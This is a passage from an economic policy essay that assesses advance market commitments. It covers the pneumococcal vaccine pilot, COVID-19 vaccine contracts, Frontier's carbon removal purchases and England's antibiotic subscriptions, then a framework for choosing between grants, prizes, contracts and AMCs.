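Supporters of AMCs most often quote two figures: 150 million children immunised and 700,000 lives saved by 2020. Both describe the results of the vaccine, not how much the AMC contributed to them. The first is conservative, since Gavi had counted 184 million children by the end of 2018. The second comes from disease models, and Gavi's report for 2019 gives it as a projection of deaths that vaccination would avert. Boston Consulting Group had estimated 230,000 to 290,000 deaths averted up to 2015.

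The donors originally hoped to prevent seven million deaths by 2030. By 2015 the projection had dropped to a little over three million, mainly because researchers had lowered their estimates of how many children the disease was killing. The number of children getting the vaccine was largely on track.

According to figures that Secure PCV cites, deaths from pneumococcus among children under five fell from 688,000 in 2000 to 211,000 in 2023. The vaccine can't account for the whole decline, because the burden of the disease in poor countries was already falling before the AMC began.

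Vaccination was also very cost-effective. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate of $83 for each disability-adjusted life year (a year of healthy life that illness, disability or early death would otherwise take). The World Health Organization's threshold for a highly cost-effective treatment is one year's income per person, which was $1,638 in Gavi countries in 2009. The $83 estimate is a forecast from 2011 and assumes that the vaccine would reach as many infants as the basic childhood vaccines do. But even at ten times the estimated cost, the vaccine would still meet the threshold.

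### What the AMC added

Kremer and colleagues say that they "lack a valid counterfactual". Nobody knows when the vaccines would have reached poor countries without the AMC, what they would have cost, or how much grant money donors would have spent instead.

How well the pneumococcal AMC did depends largely on what it is compared with. Without it, donors might have done nothing, or Gavi might have bought the vaccine in its usual way, either from its usual budget or with an extra $1.5 billion. Snyder and colleagues set out these alternatives in 2011 and thought the last was the hardest to assess. It is also the one that matters most to a funder choosing between an AMC and an ordinary contract.

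It is fairly clear that the AMC did not speed up research. Both late-stage vaccines arrived on the schedule their makers had expected before the AMC existed. Gavi's final evaluation, which drew on interviews with 71 experts, found no evidence that the pilot sped up the development of new vaccines. The Serum Institute's vaccine was not ready until 2019, even with grants from the Gates Foundation. The two original suppliers did develop four-dose vials for poor countries, which take up less refrigerated space and lower the cost of each dose.

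The evidence on factories is better. In 2009 GSK opened a $411 million plant in Singapore that could make 300 million doses a year. The plant opened after the donors' pledge but before GSK had signed a supply agreement, so the timing doesn't settle whether the pledge prompted the investment. Boston Consulting Group found that some of the expansion at both companies predated the AMC, because they also wanted to sell to richer countries, but that each then invested more because of it.

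The best evidence on uptake is a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over much the same period without an AMC. For each vaccine, Kremer and colleagues divided the share of children covered in the 73 Gavi countries by the share covered worldwide, then compared the two ratios by years since the vaccine was first introduced anywhere. Pneumococcal coverage in the Gavi countries caught up with the world rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did.

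To turn the gap into children, they added up the following over years 2 to 10:

(P/W − R/V) × W × N

P and W are coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi countries and worldwide, R and V are the same figures for the rotavirus vaccine, and N is the number of infants in Gavi countries. The sum comes to 67 million children who would have gone without the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life per dose, that is over 12 million years.

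There were six vaccine programmes that could be compared with the AMC. Three involved old vaccines. Many rich countries never introduced the yellow fever vaccine, so there was no good world rate to compare with. A comparison with the HPV vaccine would have unfairly favoured the AMC, because health workers give that vaccine to older children, who are harder to reach.

Rotavirus is still an awkward comparison. Snyder, one of the three authors, had warned with colleagues in 2011 that a change in funding priorities and early worries about safety in poor countries might have slowed that vaccine down. By contrast, campaigns had been publicising pneumococcal disease for years, and the World Health Organization had strongly recommended the vaccine before the AMC began. By March 2015 Gavi had spent $1.184 billion of its own on the pneumococcal vaccine, alongside $851 million from the AMC. Gavi's final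 evaluation concluded that the pilot sped up uptake, but that demand might well have been high anyway.

Dividing by the world rate adds another problem, because the ratio also rises when other countries do badly, and middle-income countries facing prices of $12 or more adopted this vaccine slowly. But the gap between vaccines is still there without the division. The spreadsheet *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment* puts average coverage over 12 years in 54 Gavi countries at 49% for pneumococcal vaccine, 12% for rotavirus, 9% for yellow fever and 2% for HPV.

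Another popular comparison is weaker than it looks because it measures the delay separately for each version of the vaccine. The two AMC vaccines reached poor countries about a year after rich ones, whereas the older seven-strain vaccine took nine years. But rich countries had been protecting children against pneumococcus since 2000, and the first country to use an AMC vaccine began in December 2010. According to Gavi's own *Pneumococcal AMC*, complex vaccines of this kind normally take 10 to 15 years to reach poorer countries, so the first country's wait was at the short end of normal. The other countries followed unusually quickly. Within six years, 53 Gavi countries had introduced the vaccine, compared with 19 for rotavirus vaccine over the same span.

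The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research papers, had three people evaluate the study by Kremer and colleagues (Reinstein 2023, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). All three were broadly positive. Joel Tan checked the rotavirus comparison against other vaccines and found it held up, because coverage of the alternatives was even lower. Tan also thought the estimate of healthy years was probably too high on balance, since it relied on old figures for a disease that was already declining. Dan Tortorice asked for more work with different counterfactuals. David Manheim wanted more on how to pay for technologically distant targets, for which he considered AMCs less useful.

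In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Advance Market Commitments"* (2023), Kremer, Snyder and Levin agreed that readers should treat the comparison with caution. They added that it leaves out any benefit from developing the vaccine sooner, so its estimate could be too low. That omission would matter for a malaria vaccine, but both evaluations suggest there was little such benefit for pneumococcal vaccines. Tan's check also can't settle the main doubt, because none of the other vaccines had the same money and political support.

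Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that the AMC was worthwhile if there was even a small chance it sped up adoption. This seems right compared with doing nothing. Even if the AMC deserves credit for only a tenth of the gap with rotavirus vaccine, that is still about 1.3 million years of healthy life. The whole $1.24 billion allocated to GSK and Pfizer then works out to roughly $1,000 per year of healthy life, which is below the $1,638 threshold.

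The argument doesn't show whether the AMC worked better than ordinary contracts, because donors could have used those to spend the same money on the same very good vaccine. No study has managed to test this. However, Boston Consulting Group suggests that the AMC's novelty probably attracted money that an ordinary vaccine programme would not have received. If so, part of what the AMC added was fundraising, and a second or third AMC might not appeal to donors as much.

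### The dispute over price and profit

Critics attacked the idea before anyone had tried it. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (Light 2005) called the working group's report poor advice to governments and foundations. Light wanted public money to pay for the research, and the companies that received it to give up their patents. The Center for Global Development replied that rich countries get their medicines from a mixture of public research and commercial reward, and asked why poor countries should get theirs differently. It wanted to use both kinds of funding. It also sharply rejected Light's suggestion that commercial interests had influenced the group.

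The one new supplier the pilot attracted had both grants and the prospect of sales. That fits the Center's position, but nobody can say which mattered more, so the pilot doesn't prove either side right.

Andrew Farlow, an economist at Oxford, doubted that any committee could write the terms for a vaccine years ahead. In a letter to the *Financial Times*, reproduced in *Andrew Farlow Replies to My Letter in the FT* (Barder 2005), he predicted that the terms would need heavy revision and that the scheme would do little to reward quality, later improvements or competition. He pointed out that the first vaccine to market may not be the best, as happened with polio. He thought donors would do better to fund the 10 to 15 malaria vaccines already in development.

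The working group had tried to address some of this by giving its committee some discretion and leaving room for later entrants. The pilot was an easy test of Farlow's objection, since its designers could look at two nearly finished vaccines while they wrote the specification. Even so, the Economic Expert Group had to add the supply commitments and the purchase guarantee to the original plan. Farlow was largely right about competition but too pessimistic about improvements, given the four-dose vials. Gavi's final evaluation found the pilot relatively ineffective at getting suppliers to compete on price, and attributed this to the Serum Institute's late arrival and the design of the subsidy.

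MSF complains that donors paid too much and couldn't tell because the companies kept their costs secret. It argues that if the designers had had better information and more people who knew the industry, they might have set a price below $3.50 that companies would still have accepted. It wants future funders to demand cost data before they agree to a price.

Levine had answered an earlier version of this in 2009, when reporters asked why the early price was $7 and whether the $10 that donors had discussed would have bought fewer vaccines. She said it would not, because the early price affected only how quickly a company collected its share of the fund. As for secrecy, the reasoning was public, but nobody outside the companies knew what a dose cost to make, so somebody had to make a judgement.

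Her answer about the $7 is correct, but it doesn't cover the long-term price of $3.50, which applied to every dose for ten years. By the end of 2019 the contracts covered 1.65 billion doses, so each 50 cents of that price came to about $825 million, more than half the AMC fund. If donors overpaid, most of the overpayment came from the long-term price.

Kremer and colleagues defend the $3.50 price. They argue that it should be judged against the lowest price a company would accept, which can be well above its manufacturing cost because the top-up might not cover the whole cost of a factory and the company may fear that richer customers will demand the same discount. They also think that offering too little was a bigger risk than offering too much, since a refusal would have left children without the vaccine. The price was also low for this market, in which the American government was paying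 $137 a dose in 2019.

They concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less from the start. Both signed up, although one probably had much higher costs than the other, and both stayed when the price fell to around $3.

The Serum Institute's $2 price strengthens MSF's case a little. It shows that a company could profitably make a vaccine for much less, or was at least willing to sell it for less. But the Serum Institute had a cheaper process, grants, and ten more years to work on it, so its price doesn't show that Pfizer would have signed for $2 in 2010. Without the companies' cost data, the size of any overpayment will stay unknown, and the designers' efforts to get that data had largely failed.

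MSF also objects to who got the money. GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the fund, and 5% went to the Serum Institute, whose executive director said he had always expected "maybe a few crumbs left for us". MSF wanted the contracts to require the established companies to share their technology with manufacturers in developing countries, but the contracts included no such requirement.

Kremer and colleagues reply that holding back part of the fund may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter the market. They argue that the main gain from its entry would come later, through competition in countries outside Gavi and after the AMC ended. They also hoped that a domestic supplier would persuade India to expand its programme. India had waited until 2017 to introduce the vaccine, and then in only five states. India now uses the Serum Institute's vaccine. Outside Gavi, the competition has so far done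 little for most middle-income buyers.

Keeping the reserve meant ordering fewer doses in the years when countries were short of vaccine, and it achieved little in return. When the donors withdrew what was left of it in 2020, other manufacturers were still a year or two from having a vaccine that could qualify.

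## Has it worked for anything other than childhood vaccines?

Funders have used advance promises to buy COVID-19 vaccines, carbon removal and antibiotics, with some success. But none of these schemes is an AMC in the strict sense, because the buyer chooses whom to pay.

### COVID-19 vaccines

In July 2020 the American government signed its pay-on-success contract for 100 million doses of the vaccine that Pfizer was developing with the German firm BioNTech. It agreed to pay $1.95 billion and got an option to buy another 500 million doses (Lauerman, 2020, *U.S. government secures 100 million doses of Pfizer, BioNTech vaccine*). Other companies in Operation Warp Speed got push funding. The Millennial Source's *US government agrees to pay Pfizer US$1.95 billion for 100 million doses* (2020) reports $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca and $483 million for Moderna, while Pfizer received nothing towards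 development. BioCentury's *U.S. shows it's willing to pay more per dose* (2020) describes Pfizer's contract as the programme's first for doses alone.

The Works in Progress essay *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), by someone who helped launch Frontier, counts Operation Warp Speed's guaranteed orders for 900 million doses as an AMC. But only companies with their own contracts could collect any of that money.

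In an emergency, contracts with named companies have an advantage over an open offer. Suppose a government offers to buy the first 300 million qualifying doses from anyone. A company that expects to finish third hesitates to build a factory, because the money may be gone by then. If the government instead signs three contracts for 100 million doses each, every company knows its order stands even if a rival finishes first. If each company has an independent 50% chance of success, the government has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one vaccine. It may pay for more doses than it needs, but that cost is small compared with the harm from a month's delay. In the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA, DoD engage Pfizer for millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses*, the health secretary, Alex Azar, gave much the same reason for signing several contracts, describing them as a portfolio.

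The drawback is that officials have to know who the candidates are. This was easy in July 2020, because the leading vaccines were already in human trials. It is much harder when the best supplier may be a company that doesn't exist yet.

For the same reason, we can't credit the contract with the invention. BioNTech (2020) announced on the day of the deal that it expected to start the final stage of trials that month and to seek regulatory review as early as October. The partners were already planning to make up to 100 million doses by the end of 2020 and perhaps 1.3 billion by the end of 2021. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 11 December. Later that month the government ordered another 100 million doses at the same price, and Pfizer (2020) expected to deliver all 200 million by the end of July 2021.

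Pfizer's vaccine wasn't purely a product of pull funding either, since the German government had granted BioNTech up to €375 million in September 2020. Pfizer would almost certainly have found customers during the pandemic without the American promise. The promise probably made it less risky to manufacture doses before the trial results came in, and it certainly gave the United States an early place in the queue.

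Poorer countries were further back in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. In June 2020 Gavi opened the COVAX AMC, a fund to buy them for 92 low- and middle-income economies. The fund later received the money left over from the pneumococcal pilot. Despite its name, it worked mainly as a purchasing fund and offered no standing top-up that any manufacturer with a suitable vaccine could claim. Gavi negotiated advance contracts with particular manufacturers and also distributed doses donated by rich countries.

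COVAX as a whole aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but didn't reach 1 billion until mid-January 2022. Rich governments had signed their contracts earlier and already had the money, while Gavi was still raising funds as it negotiated. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in the spring of 2021 India held back vaccine exports to deal with its own outbreak. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had shipped nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies.

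An AMC is meant to reassure suppliers who doubt that anyone will buy. In 2021 every vaccine maker could sell all it made, so another promise to buy did little unless it came early enough to pay for extra factories. It also did not protect buyers from governments that blocked exports.

### Carbon removal: how Frontier chooses its suppliers

Frontier's buyers pay companies to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it for more than 1,000 years. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier in 2022 with $925 million. According to an essay in Works in Progress, the world had spent only about $30 million on such removal by then. The founders wanted to increase demand roughly thirtyfold, a figure the essay calls "more art than science". Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced a second round from buyers including Google,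 Salesforce and the AI company Anthropic, which took the total to $1.8 billion.

Carbon removal suits an AMC in one respect, because nobody knows which method will turn out best. The candidates include machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, crushed rock that absorbs it on farmland, and plant waste turned into oil and pumped underground. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* requires every method to have a path to costing less than $100 a tonne and removing more than half a billion tonnes a year.

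No company can do that today, so Frontier buys expensive tonnes of carbon removal from companies that might be able to later. Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Susan Athey, economists who had worked on AMCs, advised on the design. One of them asked, "Is this even an AMC?" Works in Progress concedes that Frontier is closer to a collection of milestone contracts, because it pays for an intermediate product.

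Frontier also has no published price that a qualifying company can claim. Its *Apply for offtake* describes the process for large contracts. A company sends in basic information, and Frontier invites some applicants to submit a full application, including a spreadsheet of projected costs. Outside experts review the application, and staff spend about half a day at the site. Frontier then writes a memo for its buyers and negotiates the price. It considers whether the method meets its criteria, whether the team can deliver, whether the purchase would speed things up, and whether it already has too much of that kind of removal. A company can therefore meet every technical criterion and still get no contract, an outcome the 2005 vaccine blueprint ruled out.

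Young companies can get push funding through a prepurchase, typically $500,000 paid before they remove any carbon. Most of the money goes into contracts that pay on delivery, which Frontier calls offtakes. In 2025, these made up $254 million of the $264 million that its buyers contracted (Frontier, 2026).

Offtake terms are lenient to suppliers. The contract fixes a price and a volume, but a supplier that falls short pays no damages (Bebbington, 2024, *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template*). The buyers can withdraw only in a few listed circumstances, such as when the supplier misses a minimum quantity and can't put it right. These limits are mostly meant to reassure lenders. If the buyers must pay for every valid tonne, a bank has one less reason to refuse a loan, and a small company can build its plant years before the first payment. The bank still bears the risk that the technology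 fails.

### What Frontier has bought and received

According to Frontier's *Progress*, by October 2026 the buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon removal, an average of about $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5% of the amount contracted.

Much of the other 95% isn't due yet. In a typical deal, announced in December 2025, the Canadian company NULIFE will receive $44.2 million for removing 122,000 tonnes between 2026 and 2030, about $362 a tonne (Frontier, 2025). But some deliveries are late. Frontier told its buyers in January 2026 that many suppliers had run into delays or delivered less than promised. Equipment performed worse as companies scaled it up, underground storage took a long time to open, and registries were slow to verify removals.

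Deliveries are at least growing quickly. They roughly doubled in 2025 to about 23,000 tonnes, and Frontier's suppliers have delivered almost 64,000 tonnes since November 2025. The suppliers also began building plants in 2025 that should eventually remove 1.4 million tonnes a year. Still, their total deliveries over four years are less than a five-thousandth of what Frontier wants a single method to remove each year.

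About 3% of all the long-lasting carbon removal ever contracted has been delivered, according to *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026), a report from the market tracker CDR.fyi. Among buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier, the figure is 13%. These buyers account for only 17% of the tonnes contracted but 90% of those delivered.

This is partly because they buy different things. Biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste, accounted for 80% of the tonnes delivered in 2025, and Frontier has no approved method for measuring it. Biochar is relatively cheap and available now. Frontier is trying to help develop technologies that need more support, so its deliveries will probably take longer.

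Prices have mostly risen so far. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of an independent scientific assessment, gives average contract prices across the market. The last column shows Frontier's own estimates of what each method could cost at very large scale.

| Method | Price in 2024, $ per tonne | Price in 2025, $ per tonne | Possible cost at scale, $ per tonne |
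|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering carbon dioxide from the air | 315 | 593 | 200–300 |
| Spreading crushed rock on farmland | 303 | 407 | 75–200 |
| Burning plant matter and capturing the carbon dioxide | 245 | 364 | 60–200 |
| Storing oil made from plant waste | 337 | 362 | 60–200 |
| Adding alkaline material to water | 451 | 279 | 70–200 |

These averages are based on few public deals, and one large contract can shift them, so they don't prove that costs are rising. But they don't yet show the fall in costs that early purchases are supposed to cause. Even Frontier's estimate for filtering carbon dioxide from the air is above the $100 target.

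### What Frontier added

The best evidence that Frontier made a difference comes from the companies it paid. In an anonymous survey at the end of 2023, 71% of the founders in its latest group of prepurchases told Frontier that its launch had played a role in their decision to start a carbon removal company, and 94% said it had sped up their company. People who have just received money from a funder are likely to speak well of it, and the survey left out everyone Frontier had rejected. Even so, getting people to start companies because of a promise is what an AMC is supposed to do, and there is no comparable evidence for the pneumococcal pilot.

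Frontier also reports that its buyers were the first customer for 26 of 33 companies with prepurchases and the first to sign an offtake with 9 of 11. This is encouraging, though the companies might have found other customers without Frontier.

The number of carbon removal companies has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds, but not all of that growth is due to Frontier. By April 2026 Microsoft had bought 78.5% of all disclosed tonnes and Frontier 4% or 5%, according to Rink. Microsoft bought its share through ordinary deals with suppliers. Giving Green, which advises climate donors, recommends Frontier to businesses in its *Frontier Recommendation* but is unsure whether Frontier is nearly as cost-effective as the group's top non-profits.

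Microsoft's purchases also show why a binding promise is useful. In April 2026 its staff reportedly said that the company had paused new deals, and no other buyer was large enough to replace it. A company that joins Frontier signs an agreement to spend a set total on a yearly schedule, so it can't stop as easily. But there is no escrow, so each buyer keeps its money until it has to pay.

A larger doubt is whether demand for carbon removal will last after Frontier's money runs out. Poor countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine and could keep buying it if the price was low enough. Nobody gets direct use from a tonne of carbon dioxide removed from the air, so lasting demand has to come from governments. Without it, Frontier could be building what Works in Progress calls "a bridge to nowhere". The second round of funding therefore favours places where a government has passed a suitable law or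 seems likely to. Frontier plans to use this funding for 10 to 15 large bets, through contracts lasting 8 to 10 years.

### Measuring something the buyer cannot see

Carbon removal purchases depend almost entirely on measurement, because there is no user who would stop them if the product didn't work. A clinic would eventually notice if a vaccine failed, but a company that buys a worthless tonne of carbon removal can still count it towards its climate target unless somebody exposes the error.

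When Frontier began, no outside registry had rules for measuring permanent carbon removal. Frontier's *Approved credit issuers & protocols for offtakes* now requires large suppliers to use an approved registry and an approved measurement method. The registry issues a credit for each tonne after an independent verifier has checked the supplier's data. By March 2026, Frontier had reviewed seven registries and approved four.

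Several rules deal with the incentives of the people doing the checking. Frontier looks for registries that don't sell credits or develop projects, and whose fees don't rise with the number of credits they issue. It also wants controls on conflicts of interest between verifiers and suppliers. Two of the approved registries, Isometric and Puro, assign the verifiers themselves and rotate them regularly so that suppliers can't choose a lenient one. Independent scientists help review the measurement methods. For small prepurchases, Frontier skips the registry and asks outside scientists whether the buyers should accept a delivery.

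The measurement method can change during a Frontier contract. Bebbington explains that buyers, suppliers and registries can all propose a change, but suppliers can't impose one on buyers, and the price and contracted quantity stay the same. If better science shows that a field of crushed rock absorbs a fifth less carbon than expected, the supplier has a fifth fewer tonnes to sell. The vaccine blueprint, by contrast, almost forbade its committee to tighten the requirements. Frontier's approach is sensible when nobody is sure how to measure the product, but it adds to the supplier's risk.

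These rules make cheating harder, but they can't resolve uncertainty about how much carbon some methods remove. Gas that a machine captures and injects underground can be checked fairly directly, while suppliers that add alkaline material to the sea need an ocean model to estimate how much carbon dioxide the water has absorbed. Johnstone and colleagues find that there are still few independent assessments of real-world performance, and that measurements for crushed rock and ocean methods are significantly uncertain. The evidence is therefore much stronger for some of the 91,837 delivered tonnes than for others.

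### Paying for antibiotics that stay on the shelf

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics that doctors use widely, so a new drug for resistant infections should mostly stay in reserve. A company paid per dose therefore earns little from it. The American firm Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy ten months later. Topping up the price of each dose would be a poor remedy because it would encourage companies to sell as much of the drug as possible.

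In 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England began a pilot in which it pays for two antibiotics by subscription. Shionogi, which makes cefiderocol, and Pfizer, which supplies ceftazidime–avibactam, each receive a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year, however much hospitals use. In return they have to keep the drugs available. The NHS has since turned the pilot into a scheme for the whole United Kingdom, with larger fees for more valuable drugs.

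The NHS pilot wasn't an AMC, since it picked two antibiotics that were already on sale and so couldn't have caused their invention. It is too early to credit it with any other new antibiotic. The fee is also too small to prompt new research alone. The NHS capped it at £10 million a year for ten years, or £100 million in total, as a fair British share of a worldwide reward. Companies will start new research only if they expect other rich countries to pay their shares.

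The pilot showed that a public buyer can put a price on availability and write a contract for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses medicines for the NHS, had to estimate benefits that sales figures miss, such as having a working drug ready when older ones fail. But a subscription pays the same fee even for a drug that doctors dislike, until the contract ends or the buyer cancels it, so the buyer gives up the market test and relies on the assessors to value the drug correctly. A funder would face the same trade-off with any product whose value depends little on how many units people use, including a published method that anyone can copy for free.

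### Why there have been so few

Only a handful of AMCs have followed the pneumococcal pilot in 17 years. The Center for Global Development says this is because the sums are large, the schemes take a long time to design, and few institutions can run them.

Frontier's experience supports all three, though it took only about seven months to go from idea to launch, with help from an existing Stripe programme. The founders approached nearly 100 companies, most of which weren't interested. Those that joined usually had someone inside who argued for it. Running the scheme then took about sixteen people, and the early contracts each took six months to negotiate, until a lawyer rewrote the template and cut that to two months.

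Works in Progress says that good teams are probably scarcer than money. That may be true for a scheme of Frontier's size, but it is less convincing for the largest ones. The Market Shaping Accelerator, a group at the University of Chicago that designs pull funding, thought the $3.5 billion price for new antiviral drugs was too high, so it never tried to raise the money, even though it had estimated that the drugs would bring more than $1,000 of benefit for every dollar spent.

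That proposal is now on a list of seven designs that the Accelerator's director published in August 2026, in the hope that people who have made fortunes from AI will pay for them:

| What the money would buy | Size of the promise | Estimated value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiviral drugs that work against many viruses | About $3.5 billion | Over $1,000 of benefit per $1 | Designed |
| A COVID-19 vaccine that works against all variants | $4.7–6.4 billion | Over $100 per $1 | Designed |
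| A test for sepsis in newborn babies | $60 million | $39 per year of healthy life | Raising money |
| Sensors for safe drinking water | About $12 million | Under $200 per year of healthy life | Raising money |
| New uses of existing drugs for neglected diseases | $30–50 million per drug and disease | Varies | Designed |
| New uses of generic drugs for common American diseases | About $1 billion per drug and disease | Saves money | Designed |
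| A vaccine that cuts methane from livestock | About $700 million | Over $12 per $1 | Designed |

The $10–12 billion total includes one drug and one disease in each of the two rows on new uses, so a funder who wanted several would need more money. The two pandemic products account for over 80% of the total. The value estimates come from the group asking for the money, which warns against comparing them across rows because they count different benefits over different periods.

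Britain has also announced new AMCs in areas including AI hardware and low-carbon concrete, according to the Center for Global Development. But only two schemes on the Accelerator's list, the sepsis test and the water sensors, have reached the fundraising stage. Together they need $72 million, less than 1% of the total.

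## When is a commitment better than a grant, a prize or a contract?

An AMC takes a long time to design and ties up a lot of money, so a funder needs to know when something simpler would work as well. Clancy and colleagues offer a framework for deciding, written for American officials, who can choose from more than a dozen funding mechanisms and tend to stick with those their agency already uses. The framework starts from what the funder knows, because a funder can only tie payment to things it can describe and check.

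### Three questions about what the funder knows

*Can the funder state the problem clearly?* "Improve our understanding of ageing" is a worthy aim but too broad to determine which work would count.

*Can the funder specify a solution?* This is harder than describing a problem. "Improve pandemic preparedness" is specific enough for a grant, but a prize or an AMC needs something like "a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus". If the target is vague, the funder can claim that a product fell short and keep the money. Companies that foresee this will invest too little, which is the hold-up problem again.

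*Can the funder identify capable performers before the work starts?* The funder can ask for proposals, hold an auction or consult experts, but these methods help only if their results predict who will succeed. If all the candidates are about equally good, the funder can choose any of them.

The table lists the mechanisms that Clancy and colleagues favour for each set of answers. A relative prize rewards the best entry, while an absolute prize rewards an entry that reaches a fixed target.

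| State the problem? | Specify a solution? | Identify performers? | Favoured mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | No | Research tax credits; building up a field by training people |
| No | – | Yes | Grants to researchers who set their own agenda; in-house research |
| Yes | No | No | Relative prizes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Research contracts; managed research programmes; joint ventures |
| Yes | Yes | No | Absolute prizes; milestone payments; AMCs; subsidies per unit |
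| Yes | Yes | Yes | Purchase contracts; grants for specific projects; loans |

They favour these mechanisms because each uses everything the funder knows. An AMC would also be possible if all three answers were yes, but then the funder can usually do better by choosing a supplier. Companies competing for an open offer want compensation for the risk that a rival succeeds first, and several may pay for the same research.

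An AMC is therefore favoured only when the answers are yes, yes and no, and even then it has three alternatives. An absolute prize suits a result the world needs only once, such as a design that anyone can copy. An AMC makes more sense when the benefit depends on many units reaching users who can refuse a bad product. If the product already has a commercial market, a simple subsidy per unit can add to private demand. Milestone payments help companies that can't wait for their money.

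### When the funder cannot specify the solution

Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a funder can state but whose solution it can't specify. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks but be unable to describe a verifiably safe system or a test for one. Without such a specification, the funder can't use AMCs, absolute prizes or milestone payments. The choice among the remaining mechanisms depends on whether the funder knows who could do the work.

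The framework favours a relative prize, which goes to the best entry, when the funder doesn't know in advance how good that entry will be. For example, the American defence research agency DARPA offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a desert course, so it didn't have to predict the winning time. Teams the funder has never heard of can enter. The drawback is that the funder may have to pay for the best of a poor set of entries. A relative prize would also fail if the judges couldn't compare entries, for example if they couldn't tell which of two methods made an AI system safer.

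If the funder knows a capable team, it can sign a research contract with them. The contract sets out the work, the budget and the deadline, and the funder pays the team whether or not the idea succeeds. This suits questions such as whether a proposed safety method works at all, because a careful negative result is also worth paying for.

In a managed research programme, a director oversees a portfolio of projects and can redirect money as results come in. DARPA is the usual model. This suits fields where people can only find out what a solution looks like by trying several approaches. But it depends heavily on the director, and few people can do that job well. The framework also favours research joint ventures, in which the funder and an outside institution share equipment and expertise.

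Clancy and colleagues mention AI safety only in passing, and their example concerns a whole AI system. A funder may find it easier to specify something narrower, such as a security device or a test with a stated error rate.

### Why guaranteed demand worked for corn ethanol and not for cellulosic ethanol

A buyer may be able to specify a product that no one can make yet. In 2007 the United States passed a law requiring fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel. Corn ethanol, made from the starch in the grain, met its targets through 2022, but cellulosic ethanol, made from the fibrous parts of plants, fell far short. According to Clancy and colleagues, this was because companies already knew how to make corn ethanol and mostly needed customers, while cellulosic ethanol still needed advances in science and engineering.

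The law called for 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2022, according to the *Overview for Renewable Fuel Standard* from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the scheme. The agency cut that to 0.63 billion gallons, or 4% of the original target, in its *Final Volume Standards for 2020, 2021, and 2022*.

Even the smaller targets depended on a broader definition of cellulosic fuel. In 2014 EPA began to count fuels that had not originally qualified (Powell, *Effectiveness of the Renewable Fuel Standard in Sparking Innovation*, 2018). Most of the "cellulosic" fuel it expects through 2027 is gas from sources such as landfills (EPA, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program*, 2026). EPA still had to reduce the 2025 requirement by about 12%.

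Matthew Clancy had studied this failure before working on the framework. *Mandates and the Incentives for Innovation* (Clancy and Moschini, 2014) models an inventor who can license a cheaper way of making a clean fuel. A mandate guarantees the fuel a share of the market, so even a small improvement can earn royalties on every gallon in that share. But the mandate guarantees no extra sales to an inventor who makes the fuel good enough to replace petrol altogether. A carbon tax rewards that inventor more, because it makes every gallon of petrol more expensive. In the model, mandates therefore encourage small improvements relatively well and large ones poorly. A later version, *Mandates and the Incentive for Environmental Innovation* (Clancy and Moschini, 2015), found that a mandate can still be better than no policy.

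The ethanol case is weaker evidence about AMCs than it first appears, because demand for cellulosic fuel was never fully guaranteed. The agency could waive the targets, and by 2014 it had done so for five years in a row. Fuel suppliers could also meet part of their obligation by buying waiver credits from the agency. An investor who doubted the promise would not have invested even if the science had been ready. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026) lists further reasons the whole scheme missed its targets, including poor infrastructure, limited federal help and slow approval of new fuels. Corn ethanol, meanwhile, had a tax credit and protection from imports until the end of 2011.

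The case also shows that the three questions are incomplete. The law defined cellulosic fuel quite precisely, by its raw material and a 60% cut in greenhouse gas emissions. A funder could have answered yes, yes and no, and concluded that an AMC was suitable. Clancy and colleagues treat the ability to specify a solution as a sign that a technology is mature, but people can often describe a product long before they can make it. The funder also has to ask whether companies could plausibly finish the research before the offer expires, and whether they could afford to try.

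### Waiting for payment and working apart

Pull funding requires companies to finance their own work, and they usually pay more for capital than a government does. Suppose research costs $6 million and the reward arrives five years later. A company whose investors want 15% a year needs a reward of about $12.1 million. A government that borrows at 4% could fund the same research at the start, which would cost it about $7.3 million with interest after five years. The gap widens with each year of delay.

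Some teams can't raise the money they need in advance, whatever return they offer. Pull funding makes participating teams try harder, but it can lower the overall chance of success if it shuts out the people with the best ideas. Clancy and colleagues suggest helping such teams with milestone payments, loans or grants at the start. Grants give weaker incentives, though a team that hopes for another grant has a reason to do good work.

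NASA's supply flights to the International Space Station are an example. NASA replaced a single-company contract with an open competition that paid fixed sums for agreed milestones, which let less wealthy companies such as SpaceX take part. Jones and Lerner (2026), in *Entrepreneurship and Innovation Policy and the Economy*, report that the cost of reaching low orbit fell from about $10,200 per kilogram in the mid-1990s to $2,600 by 2020. The milestone payments don't explain the whole drop, because electronics and software improved over the same period and private demand for satellites grew.

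Open offers can also lead companies to duplicate research wastefully. In the lead-sensor example, a company earns $10.50 on each subsidised sale. If two companies succeed and split the million sales equally, each earns $5.25 million from them, less than the $6 million it spent on research. Companies that expect this will want a larger fund before they start.

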